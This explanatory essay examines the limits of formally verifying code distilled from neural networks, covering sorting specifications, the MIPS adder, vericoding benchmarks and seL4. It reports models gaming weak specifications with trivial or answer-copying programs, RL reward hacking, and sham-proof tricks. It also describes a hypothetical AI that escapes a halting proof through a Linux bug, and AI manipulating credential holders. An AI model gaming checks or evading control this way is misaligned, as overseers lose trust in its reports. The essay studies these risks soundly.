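# Formal specification of real-world safety as the limit on verified code distilled from AI models

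## What a proof about a program covers and what it leaves open

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a formal specification for every permitted input. A formal specification is a statement, in a language a machine can reason about, of what the program must or must not do. Most programmers instead rely on testing, which means running the program on some inputs and checking the output. Testing takes little effort, but it can miss an error for a long time if nobody tries the inputs that trigger it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a security flaw in Bash, a standard component of Unix, that went undiscovered for 25 years.

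Some AI safety researchers want guarantees of this kind for what neural networks learn. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI should generally not run as a neural network. A network would do the learning, and people or other AI systems would then turn what it had learned into ordinary program code (distilled code). Nobody would run that code without a proof that it meets a formal specification. Critics answer that this moves the difficulty to writing the specification, because "causes no harm" has no agreed formal statement and a proof can establish only that the code meets the specification as written. Whether anyone can extract such code from a large network is a separate question. If they can, and the code performs as well as the network did, what is a proof about it worth?

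### A sorting program and its proof

Take a program that puts a list of numbers in ascending order. One simple method, insertion sort, takes the items one at a time and slots each into its place in a second list that is already in order. To prove the program correct, someone first has to state what "correct" means, and a natural first attempt is that the output is in order:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

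If a specification requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets it, because the empty list has no two items that could be out of order. The Lean course notes *Week 9* give this example. Appel (2013) has students rewrite a sorting program as homework so that it fills the array with zeros, and then prove that it meets the specification. In *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington lecture slide, the program overwrites the array's contents with 1, 2, 3 and so on. These proofs are valid, but the specification is too weak because it doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

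The repair is a second condition, that the output contains exactly the input's items, each as many times as before. In mathematical terms the output is a permutation of the input:

for every list xs, sort(xs) is in order, and sort(xs) is a permutation of xs

The second condition would not do alone either, since a program that hands back its input untouched meets it. (*Week 9* offers the empty list as the example here too, which is a slip, because the empty list is a permutation only of itself. The slip is in the explanatory text, which no machine checks.)

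The proof that insertion sort meets the repaired specification works by induction on the length of the list. It relies on the facts that inserting an item into an ordered list keeps the list in order and adds that item without losing any others. For the empty list, the program returns the empty list, which meets both conditions. For any longer list, the program sorts everything after the first item and then inserts the first item. If the result for the shorter list meets both conditions, the two facts guarantee that the result for the longer one does too. Both conditions therefore hold for lists of every length.

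*Week 9* writes this argument out in Lean, a language that comes with a proof checker, which is a small trusted program that checks whether a proof is valid, regardless of who or what wrote it. Finding a proof can be very hard because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a checker for Metamath, another proof language, takes only 300 lines of Python. Because a proof can be easy to check even when it is hard to find, they would accept one from an AI system that nobody trusts. Their scheme allows AI to write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

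Even the repaired specification sets no time limit, so a program that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds an ordered one would pass, although twenty items have more than two quintillion arrangements. When applied to records instead of bare numbers, the specification also lets the program reorder records that tie. If a clerk sorts patients by date of admission and then by surname, the Smiths may no longer be in date order. A "stable" sort keeps tied records in their original order, but according to the University of Washington slide, specifying one is even more complicated.

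According to Princeton's *Sort*, a textbook chapter on this same program, nobody can prove that nothing else is missing from the specification. The requirement starts as an informal idea in somebody's head, and the chapter quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis's quip that "one can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." It recommends stating the specification in two different ways and proving the two equivalent. One version might say that each item is no larger than its neighbour on the right, and the other that this holds for every pair of items, however far apart. Attempting the proof would expose a mistake in either version, but not an omission they share. For example, both versions accept an empty list as output, whatever the input.

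These are classroom examples, but working collections also contain weak specifications. Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications to test vericoding, in which an AI writes both the code and the proof that it meets a given formal specification. They inspected a random sample of the successes by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from other languages. Where a specification in the language Dafny was weak, the AI models gave trivial solutions, and the proof checker correctly accepted them. Expert reviewers can miss weak specifications too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for finding the elements two arrays share that reviewers had labelled strong, even though the empty list satisfies it.

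### Four steps, and which of them is hard

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the making of verified code into four steps:

1. discover the algorithm and the knowledge that the task needs;
2. write the specification that the code must satisfy;
3. generate code that meets the specification;
4. generate a proof that it does.

They argue that machine learning already beats people at step 1 on many tasks. Nobody knows how to hand-write a translator or a chatbot as good as the learned ones. They call steps 3 and 4 "the two really hard steps". People have managed both for a whole operating-system kernel, seL4, but only with enormous effort, and the scheme requires producing many such systems quickly.

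They expected AI to find the proofs, because finding a proof is a search problem and machine learning had already transformed other searches, such as the search for good moves in Go. Programs can also usually be divided into parts, and a prover that can handle the parts separately needs far fewer attempts. If a proof of length n takes about 2ⁿ attempts to find, two such proofs take 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ, while a single proof of twice the length takes 2²ⁿ. With n = 20, that is about two million attempts compared with about a trillion.

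They wanted humans to stay in charge of step 2, with artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) helping to make sure that the specification includes every desirable property. They said little about how this would work. They left requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later and started with problems they regarded as well specified, such as keeping intruders out of computers.

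Tegmark and Omohundro's optimism about steps 3 and 4 has held up well. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested off-the-shelf language models on their vericoding tasks. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. On the narrower job of completing proofs about existing Dafny code, the best single model's success rate had risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89%. Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, so the results do not show that a model could produce verified software on the scale of seL4. But the trend matches their prediction, and as code and proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining difficulty lies in step 2.

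Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for testing Python programs, likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other safety methods, but thinks its advocates claim too much for it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds criticizes Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of proposals that combine a mathematical description of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Hatfield-Dodds says such a scheme has not solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the description matches the world closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather that person spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

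Both sides accept that a valid proof holds. Tegmark and Omohundro's central claim is that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, which is correct as a claim about mathematics. A sorting program that always returns the empty list, for example, can never return a list out of order. The two sides disagree about how much of what people care about will ever be part of a proved statement.

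### Where the proof stops

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels. Properties are what should always or never be true, such as that no patient ever drops off the waiting list. The specification describes what the system does, and the implementation is the code that does it. The fourth level is reality, which is the one people care about. *Formal Verification is Overrated* treats the gap between each level and the next as a substantial difficulty for every kind of formal method. Formal verification closes one of these gaps, the one between the specification and the implementation.

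The intention gap lies above the specification and is the difference between what a specification requires and what its authors wanted. The program that returned the empty list met its specification but did not do what was wanted. (Lahiri uses "intent gap" more broadly, for the distance between what a user means and what a program does.) No proof can measure the intention gap, because what the authors wanted exists only in their heads. Lahiri writes that there is no oracle for a specification's correctness "other than the user".

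The model gap lies below the implementation. A proof about a program's effects needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the gap is the difference between that description and the real world. The gap can exist even inside the computer, as Hatfield-Dodds's example of arithmetic shows. Neural networks compute with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a different sum. An analyst who treats them as real numbers reaches conclusions about a different system. Whole numbers cause a milder problem. The Lean proof of insertion sort concerns natural numbers, which have no upper limit, while a processor usually stores a number in a fixed count of bits. This matters little for sorting as long as the inputs fit, because sorting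 only compares numbers, but a program that adds them can overflow, which means the sum is too large to store. Bursuc and colleagues count overflow among the probable reasons why the language models did worse in Verus, where proofs have to account for it, than in Dafny, which uses numbers with no upper limit.

A proof also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to matter but is not itself proved. For the sorting program, this normally includes the proof checker, the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, the processor and memory, and the definitions of "in order" and "permutation". It also includes the safeguards against sham proofs. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Verus has a command, "assume(false)", that makes anything provable. A model could also rewrite the specification so that any program satisfies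 it. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for such tricks and prevent the models from changing the specification, and anyone relying on the resulting proofs would also be relying on that screening.

Engineers can keep a proof checker small enough for a person to read in an afternoon. They have less control over the size of the rest of the trusted base, because a specification grows with the requirement it expresses, and a world model grows with the part of the world that the requirement mentions.

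### An argument older than AI safety

Computer scientists were arguing about this long before anyone proposed to verify an AI. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) open their paper on program verification with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. He asks how someone who offers a precise definition of correctness intends to show that it is the same as Rosser's own vague intuitive feeling for it.

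Ten years later Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of the field, proposed teaching first-year students programming as a branch of formal mathematics, in a language that no computer on campus could run, so that they wouldn't be tempted to test their programs. The debate that followed, which Denning (1989) published as *Teaching Computing Science*, covered almost all of the present dispute. The AI researcher Terry Winograd objected that Dijkstra's picture of the programmer's job "presupposes that someone else has done all the hard work" of writing a suitable specification. The software engineer David Parnas added that real computers may lack the properties the axioms imply, and that only testing can reveal this.

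In his reply, Dijkstra called a specification a "logical firewall" between two problems. The pleasantness problem is whether an engine that meets the specification is the engine we would like to have. The correctness problem is how to design an engine that meets it. Symbol manipulation can be used on the correctness problem, while the tools for the pleasantness problem at the time were psychology and experiment. Tegmark and Omohundro's step 2 is the pleasantness problem, and steps 3 and 4 are the correctness problem. Dijkstra therefore supports their division of labour, and he thought the firewall well worth the effort wherever someone could build it. He granted, however, that the choice of specification "may be far from obvious".

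One contribution to the debate casts doubt on the firewall. Richard Karp, a theorist of algorithms, quoted his colleague John Ousterhout, whose group had spent a couple of years fixing subtle bugs in Sprite, an operating system. Many of the bugs came from the designers' mistaken ideas about how the system should behave. Ousterhout thought that in any new field of engineering, nobody can know exactly how a system should behave before building it. If he is right, people cannot finish step 2 before starting step 3, because they discover part of the specification by watching the system run.

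In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), presented at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had detected the rising moon. Officers discounted the alarm, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Smith sees no reason to think that a proof of the warning program's correctness would have prevented the error. The program processed radar echoes as its designers intended, but they had left the moon out of their model of the sky.

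In Smith's account, a program relates to a model, and the model relates to the world. A proof of correctness concerns only the first relation. It shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness". Smith held that no theory existed of the relation between model and world.

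Smith's small examples suggest that the gap between intention and specification is hard to close even when the specification doesn't have to model the world. Suppose someone specifies a program that splits a number C into A and B such that A × B = C, proves the program correct, gives it 14, and gets back 1 and 14. The obvious fix is to forbid 1, but the program may then return −1 and −14.

Physical objects are even harder to specify. Suppose a buyer orders a refrigerator from a supplier who will deliver anything that satisfies the contract. The contract can fix the temperature, wattage, price and volume. It also ought to say that the refrigerator must not weigh more than a ton or fling out projectiles when someone opens the door, along with hundreds of other conditions that no buyer would think to write down. A specification can also be too strict. A refrigerator that must always stay between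 3 and 6 degrees fails its specification when a customer puts a running toaster inside or pulls out the plug. People can use incomplete contracts because they interpret them with common sense, which a proof checker lacks.

In 1985 the largest programs anyone could verify had several hundred lines, and Smith contrasted this with the ten million that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence project, would need. seL4 and automated provers have since weakened this argument from size. Smith's argument from models has held up better. Nancy Leveson, whose textbook on safety engineering Tegmark and Omohundro praise and draw on, later wrote in a column quoted by egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If so, proofs that code meets its requirements would have prevented few of those accidents. Proofs can help a great deal against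 deliberate attacks, even if the requirements are modest, because attackers look for mistakes in the code, like the one that remained in Bash for 25 years.

Smith thought some subjects were easier to model than others. The most promising were what Winograd had called "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and relationships are clear in advance. Smith's examples were warehouse inventories, bacterial infections of the blood and the flight paths of aircraft coming in to land. Negotiations in a conflict, teaching, and anything else that depends on what people intend were much less promising.

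## A network that learned to add, rewritten as proved code

Advocates of distilled code chose arithmetic, a highly systematic subject, for their first demonstration. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) presented a small neural network that had learned to add binary numbers, a Python program that software had extracted from the network, and a proof that the program adds correctly. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark co-wrote, describes the extraction method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Tegmark called the adder a toy example, but it covers the whole process from trained network to proved code and is small enough for a reader to check each step.

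### From the network to eleven lines of Python

MIPS works on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a short list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)
yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, hᵢ is the hidden state after the network has read it, and yᵢ is the output. Training has to find the functions f and g. For addition, the network reads two binary numbers from right to left. Each input is a pair of digits, one from each number, and each output is the matching digit of the sum.

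The method first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It trains five networks of each size it tries, and accepts a size if at least one of the five gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples. For binary addition, a hidden state of two numbers was enough.

The weights of such a network look random because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, stretching or rotating the hidden state does not change the output if f and g compensate for it. MIPS uses this freedom to pick weights that are easier to read, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

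The next step treats the network as a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. When Michaud and colleagues plotted ten thousand hidden states of the adder, the points fell into four tight clusters, which encode two bits, the output digit and the carry. MIPS isn't given this encoding, so it tries all 24 ways of matching the clusters to 00, 01, 10 and 11 and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

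Once the states are bits, a finite table describes the network completely, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. For the adder, everything depends on how many of three bits (the two input digits and the old carry) are 1:

| Ones among the three bits | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The resulting program sets the new carry to 1 when the three bits sum to more than 1, and sets the output digit to 1 when an odd number of them are 1. To add 6 (0110) and 3 (0011), it works from the right. First, 0 and 1 give 1. Next, 1 and 1 give 0 and a carry. Then 1, 0 and the carry give 0 and another carry, which becomes the leftmost digit. The result is 1001, or nine. Children learn the same procedure in base ten, and engineers call it a ripple-carry adder.

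Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks that small networks had learned perfectly, and it produced correct programs for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in January 2024, solved 30 from examples but missed 13 that MIPS solved. The tasks MIPS failed included addition in bases 3 to 7. These scores are now dated, but a better extractor would not change the value of a proof about the extracted code.

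Some of the extracted programs are correct but odd. The one for a running total starts a counter at 884, subtracts each new number from it, and returns 884 minus the counter, which equals the total. Few people would trust such a program on sight, so it makes sense that Tegmark wants a proof as well.

### What the proof covers

MIPS produces only the Python program. For the adder, Michaud and colleagues converted the Python to Dafny and annotated it by hand. The annotations include loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. One of them gives the value of the carry at each position. With these annotations, Dafny's automatic verifier accepted the program. The proof therefore covers only the Dafny version, so anyone who runs the Python also relies on the conversion being correct.

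The published proof requires both inputs to have exactly ten binary digits, which limits it to the numbers from 0 to 1,023, although Tegmark told the audience that it covers "any numbers whatsoever". A computer can try all 1,048,576 pairs of numbers in that range in seconds, and the test batch used in training was a sixteenth of that size.

The specification compares the program with Dafny's own addition of ten-bit numbers. Both drop any carry out of the last position, so 1,023 + 1 = 0. The proof is valid, but anyone who expects ordinary addition will get a wrong answer whenever the sum exceeds 1,023.

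This is easy to repair. One of the tasks that Bursuc and colleagues set for vericoding states the general requirement. It defines the value of a string of bits, with the right-hand digit first, by

value(empty string) = 0
value(d followed by rest) = d + 2 × value(rest)

and then requires, for strings of any length, that the result is a string of bits and that

value(add(s, t)) = value(s) + value(t)

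A ripple-carry adder meets this if it also writes out the final carry. The proof is a short induction. Each row of the table above satisfies

c + d + carry = output + 2 × new carry

where c and d are the two input digits. Suppose the adder is right about the remaining digits, so that their result has the value value(s′) + value(t′) + new carry, where s′ and t′ are what is left of the two strings. Then the whole result has the value

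output + 2 × (value(s′) + value(t′) + new carry) = c + d + carry + 2 × value(s′) + 2 × value(t′)

which is value(s) + value(t) + carry, as required. When no digits remain, the adder writes the carry and stops. (If one string is shorter, the program fills it up with zeros.)

This version does cover all natural numbers, but it allows leading zeros. The strings 1, 01 and 001 all have the same value, so a program could put a million zeros in front of the right answer and still pass.

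### Does the proof assume what it sets out to prove?

Both specifications contain a plus sign, so someone must define addition before anyone can prove that the extracted program adds. This may seem circular, because the proof requires a correct adding function to compare the new program with, and people who already have one hardly need the new program.

The Dafny proof looks circular. Besides the comparison with Dafny's built-in addition, it includes a condition that gives each output digit as a formula in the neighbouring digits, which amounts to restating the carrying rule.

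For addition the worry is harmless, because a definition can be much simpler than a usable method. Two rules define the addition of natural numbers:

0 + n = n
(m + 1) + n = (m + n) + 1

These rules define addition as counting up by ones. Anyone can see that they are right, and a computer could run them, but adding 64-digit binary numbers this way might take 2⁶⁴ steps, or almost 600 years at a billion steps a second. A ripple-carry adder needs 64 steps. People who trust the slow method can also trust the fast one if there is a proof that both always give the same answer.

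The general reply to the worry is that a specification describes what the answer must be like, which usually takes fewer words than describing how to get it. For example, the same two conditions specify every sorting method, however intricate. Bursuc and colleagues found that the length of a specification was a poor guide to the difficulty of a task, and they point to a more extreme case from mathematics, Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state.

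The extracted adder program has eleven lines, but the Dafny functions that specify what it should compute take up about forty, mostly to convert between lists of digits and ten-bit numbers. In other cases the specification and the program are the same. One vericoding task is to count the whole numbers from a to b that are divisible by k. The specification could have defined the answer as that count, but it requires the answer to equal a formula (round b/k down, round (a − 1)/k down, and subtract the second result from the first). A model can copy the formula into the program, which makes the proof trivial. If the formula contained a mistake, the verified program would contain it too.

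Length therefore seems the wrong thing to measure. A proof adds something when people can judge the specification without already trusting the method, as they can with counting, but not when the specification is the method itself.

### Scores for tasks that come with a specification

Bursuc and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how well AI does once a specification exists. They collected tasks from earlier verification projects, sets of programming problems, and the documentation of mathematical libraries. They used language models to write formal specifications where a source had none, and to translate specifications between Dafny, Lean and Rust. They then removed any existing code and proofs. The models had to write both from the specification, usually in five attempts, with the checker's error messages to guide them.

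On one subset, the researchers also gave the models a plain-English description of the task. It didn't help, which isn't very surprising, because the checker compares the program only with the specification.

The benchmark's headline rates (82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean) pool the successes of nine models. The best single models reached 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%. In *Provably Safe AI*, a second talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) reported that success on proof-only tasks, where the code already exists, rose from 68% to 96% over the year. The 96% is also a pooled figure, and the best single model reached 89%.

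Newer systems have made these distinctions matter less. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7% on the same proof-only tasks with a single system. On Verina, one of the benchmark's Lean sources, the best model of 2025 solved 15%. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports 55%, and a prover from the company Logical Intelligence has since solved all of it. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes an agent that completed all 100 tasks in a set of Lean software proofs, or 89 under a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may use. *SeVerus* (2026) reports that the best agents solve more than 80% of 849 Rust proof tasks taken from real projects.

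Some of this can now be done on ordinary hardware. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* translates 26 of the Dafny specifications into SPARK, a verifiable form of the language Ada, and reports that a model on a desktop computer solved 25 of them. The scoring script rejects any submission for which the verifier made no checks, a mistake its author admits making once.

In all of these tests, the model starts with the statement it has to prove. Even *Vero* (2026), which has agents build whole Lean software projects, supplies the specifications and counts a project as solved only if the agent proves all of them. The scores therefore don't measure how well models write specifications, and *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) notes that most users start with only an informal description. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), AI systems had to write the specifications too, and only 56% survived an adversarial audit.

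### Verified programs that do the wrong thing

Bursuc and colleagues say they deliberately included some incomplete and inconsistent specifications in their collection, because repairing specifications is part of verification. They regard a weak specification as a valid task, though not the intended one, and they hold whoever writes the specification responsible for it.

One of their examples shows how small a defect can be. The program should sort a list and remove duplicates, and the specification requires that the output be in order and that

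x is in the output exactly when (x is in the input and x occurs once in the output)

An empty output satisfies this condition, although it reads like a reasonable way to say "each number once". No x is in an empty list, and no x occurs once in it, so both sides are false for every x and the condition holds. A model returned the empty list with a valid proof. The fix is to move the part about occurring once out of the brackets and make it a separate condition on whatever is in the output. The file also contained a worked example, a list of nine numbers with the expected answer, and running the program on that list would have exposed the error.

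Another specification covers convolution, an operation common in signal processing that combines two lists of numbers. The specification constrains only the length of the output, so a program can return the wrong numbers and still satisfy it.

Such gaps become more serious when people train a model on the checker's verdicts. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Tan (2026) rewarded a small model for Dafny programs that passed verification. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Tan then read some of the programs. For a puzzle about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. For a puzzle about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the program called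 it.

Tan had another AI model rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark, and kept the 1,149, just under half, whose specifications that model judged faithful, not too revealing and not trivial. Some tasks were rejected only for being easy, so the share with faulty specifications is smaller than the share rejected. Still, in a new training run on the filtered tasks, the average reward never rose above about 25%, which suggests that much of the earlier success came from weak specifications.

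Good specifications can also leave out something important. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition programming problems into Dafny and checked the specifications against the original problem statements. Their system produced verified programs for 127 of the 200 easy and medium problems, but only 38 of these programs passed the competition's own tests. Another 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer, as the proofs had guaranteed. Part of the slowness came from Dafny's conversion of the programs to Python, but the specifications also didn't cover speed, and nothing led the system to favor fast programs over ones that were easy to prove correct.

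### Tasks for which nobody has a specification

The people involved could fix each of these defects once they saw it, because they knew what the program was for and could state that mathematically. The same is true of all 62 MIPS tasks. A few simulate physical motion, such as an object falling under gravity, but the researchers supplied the equation for those too. A proof would show that the program follows the equation, but it would not show that real objects do, which is part of the model gap.

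People value large networks mostly for other tasks, such as translating text or recognising faces. A specification for a translator might require the output to mean the same as the input, but it would then need a formal definition of meaning. A specification for a face recogniser has to define which arrangements of pixels are pictures of a particular person, and people train networks for this task because they have no such rule.

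One substitute is to require the extracted code to agree with the original network on every input. A proof of that would be useful evidence that the extraction had worked, but the code would inherit all the network's mistakes, and no one could read the specification, because it would be the network itself. Another is to require the right answer on a million labelled photographs, but passing that test would not guarantee the right answer on any other photograph.

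Rough standards of this kind can be enough for training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the developers of Alibaba's language models, considers how to reward coding agents, and uses tests for general programming, scoring guides for the look of web pages, and the users themselves for everyday tasks. The paper argues that every such check is only a proxy for what people intend, because intentions are inherently underspecified, and that training against a proxy widens the gap between the two. A network can still learn a good deal from a proxy that is right most of the time, but a proof that a program satisfies the proxy doesn't show that the program does what people intend in the cases where the proxy is wrong.

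In the 2025 talk, Tegmark again proposed deploying verified code in place of the most powerful networks. He compared this to asking a scientist who has found a better way to fly a rocket to the space station to write it up as a program, instead of putting the scientist at the controls. The group has started with existing software, the messaging app Signal.

The rocket suits the proposal because engineers can specify where it must arrive, how fast it may be moving and how much fuel it has without knowing the new algorithm. Translation is harder to specify. Tegmark concedes that people can turn only a modest fraction of what they know into code, but conjectures that the fraction grows with intelligence, so that a superintelligent system could export far more. Even if such a system wrote out everything it knows about French as readable Python, a proof would still need a separate statement of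 what makes a translation good.

Tegmark gave a partial answer in his 2023 talk. He expects that most of a large language model's parameters store facts and only a small part implements algorithms, so people could separate the two and prove things about the algorithms. For a translation program, they might prove that it always finds the right entry in its dictionary and applies its grammar rules as written. The proof would not cover whether "bank" means a river bank or a savings bank, because that choice would depend on the stored material. They could also prove that the program always finishes, stays within its memory, and never sends the text to anyone else, since none of those properties requires a definition of meaning.

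## Operating systems and messaging apps: specifying security

Advocates of verified AI would begin with computer security, where they think people can already state what they want, rather than with a task like translation, which may never have a good specification. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to formally specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

### Writing out the credentials property

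Call the list of everything that happens in a computer, in order, a history. One way to write the property is then:

for every possible history, every account a and every command c in that history,
if the computer carries out c on behalf of a,
then earlier in the same session someone presented a credential valid for a

A computer that refuses every command satisfies this, just as the empty list satisfied the first specification of sorting. A usable version must also require the computer to let in people with valid credentials. Neither condition is hard to translate into Lean or Dafny, but it is harder to define "command" and "valid" to cover what the computer's owner is worried about.

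A thief who removes a computer's disk and reads it on another machine gets the data without giving the first computer any command, so no history of the program includes the theft. Software can also change memory without writing to it. On some memory chips, rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of cells flips bits in the next row, which might hold another user's permissions. A proof of the property normally assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it.

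"Valid" usually means that the credential matches a record in the computer, whoever presents it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code guarding American nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. A launch system with that code could meet the specification, since anyone who typed eight zeros would be presenting a valid credential. The same is true of anyone who finds a password on a sticky note or copies a key from a badly protected phone. The proof therefore provides little security unless credentials are hard to guess and only authorised users have them.

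An attacker can always guess. An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, and a program that tries a thousand a second gets through them all in 28 hours. Because no specification can make a lucky guess impossible, cryptographers limit its probability instead. If a key consists of n random bits, an attacker who makes q guesses succeeds with probability at most

q / 2ⁿ

An attacker who makes a billion guesses a second for a century has about a one in 10²⁰ chance of guessing a 128-bit secret. Systems that rely on digital signatures also assume that the attacker cannot solve certain mathematical problems quickly, and nobody has proved that those problems are hard.

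Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people who hold valid credentials. If an administrator logs in and does what a convincing caller asks, the computer has still met its specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro anticipate much of this. They want proofs about hardware as well as software, chips that erase their keys when they detect tampering, and sensors that check one another. They also want secure hardware to enforce precise conditions for dangerous actions, so that corrupting a few people is not enough to trigger one. They cite an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip, and a rare instruction charges it until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's intended design would not cover the capacitor, which isn't part of that design. Their open problems include detecting every physically possible attack and limiting the error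 that comes from treating a physical object as a computation.

Writing the sentence is therefore "quite easy", but it is harder to establish the conditions under which it protects an actual computer. People can at least write many of those conditions down, as the developers of seL4 have done.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what each program can do with memory and devices. In 2009 its developers proved that the C code does what its specification requires. That didn't settle whether the kernel was secure, because the specification itself might have allowed a leak. Later proofs added integrity (no program can change data without authorisation) and confidentiality (no program can learn information without authorisation). NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute that developed the kernel, announced the confidentiality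 theorem for 8,830 lines of C. Proofcraft (2026), a company that continues the work, completed all three proofs in August 2026 for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in most phones.

Stating confidentiality took some ingenuity, because "learning a secret" sounds like something that happens in a mind. The theorem replaces it with a comparison. Suppose the security policy forbids any information to flow from program B to program A, and take two states of the machine, s and t, that differ only in B's secrets. In simplified form:

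if s and t look the same to A,
then after any number of steps the resulting states still look the same to A

If A could work out even one bit of B's secret, some pair of states would break this rule. (The full theorem also handles policies under which information may reach A through a third program.)

The guarantee depends on what "look the same" means. In seL4's model, A can read the memory it has access to but cannot measure time, so the theorem does not cover a program that infers a secret from how long an operation takes. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, extract secrets from most modern processors by timing memory accesses.

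seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the hardware model omits some channels through which information can leak, and that the confidentiality proof holds only for the channels in the model. The proofs also assume that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM) and about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code are correct, that the hardware works as modeled, and that nobody has tampered with it. Some devices, such as many network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or well behaved, so anyone who installs one has to verify its driver too. The 2013 theorem required users to turn this access off.

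Some of the listed assumptions are no longer needed. The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct, but an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output for several kinds of processor. The developers regard such a list as an advantage because a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. They also think these assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in the proof. They accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to check those by other means.

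### Attacks and bugs in verified systems

One of those means is to invite an attack, as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Its contractors rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. On the helicopter they used seL4 to separate critical functions from the rest. A red team of attackers working for the programme then had six weeks to break in. The team started with control of the part of the system that ran the camera, but could not get from there to the flight controls. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme whose first focus is cybersecurity, Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that the approach can work and notes that the tests included a manned helicopter.

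The red team's failure is useful evidence, although it doesn't prove that no attack exists. The team attacked the actual machine and could have exploited any false assumption they found about it.

Other verified systems have done less well. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers must keep their data consistent, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In Chapar, for example, the connecting code did not guard against the network delivering the same message twice. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems.

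A more recent case follows the same pattern. AI agents produced lean-zip, a compression program with a proof of correctness in Lean. According to sambowne and Spindler (2026), in *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*, someone then used the AI model Claude to test it on unusual inputs. The 105 million runs turned up two bugs, both outside the verified code.

For ordinary reliability, these are good results. Proofs removed the errors they covered, and people now know where to look for the rest, but so would an intelligent attacker. One critic of Tegmark's scheme imagines a proof that an AI program will halt within a day, supposedly too soon for it to take over the world. The program starts, exploits a bug in Linux to turn itself into a different program, and never shuts down. The proof was valid, but it covered only the original program on a machine without that bug.

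A better specification would make this harder. It could require a proof that the program, besides halting, never requests any operating system service outside a short list of harmless ones. Running the program on a verified kernel would block more attacks. The program might still exploit a hardware fault, such as memory cells that flip when a program reads neighbouring cells too often.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue for proof because a computer has only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. If they are right, such an AI may also exploit an assumption that is true only most of the time.

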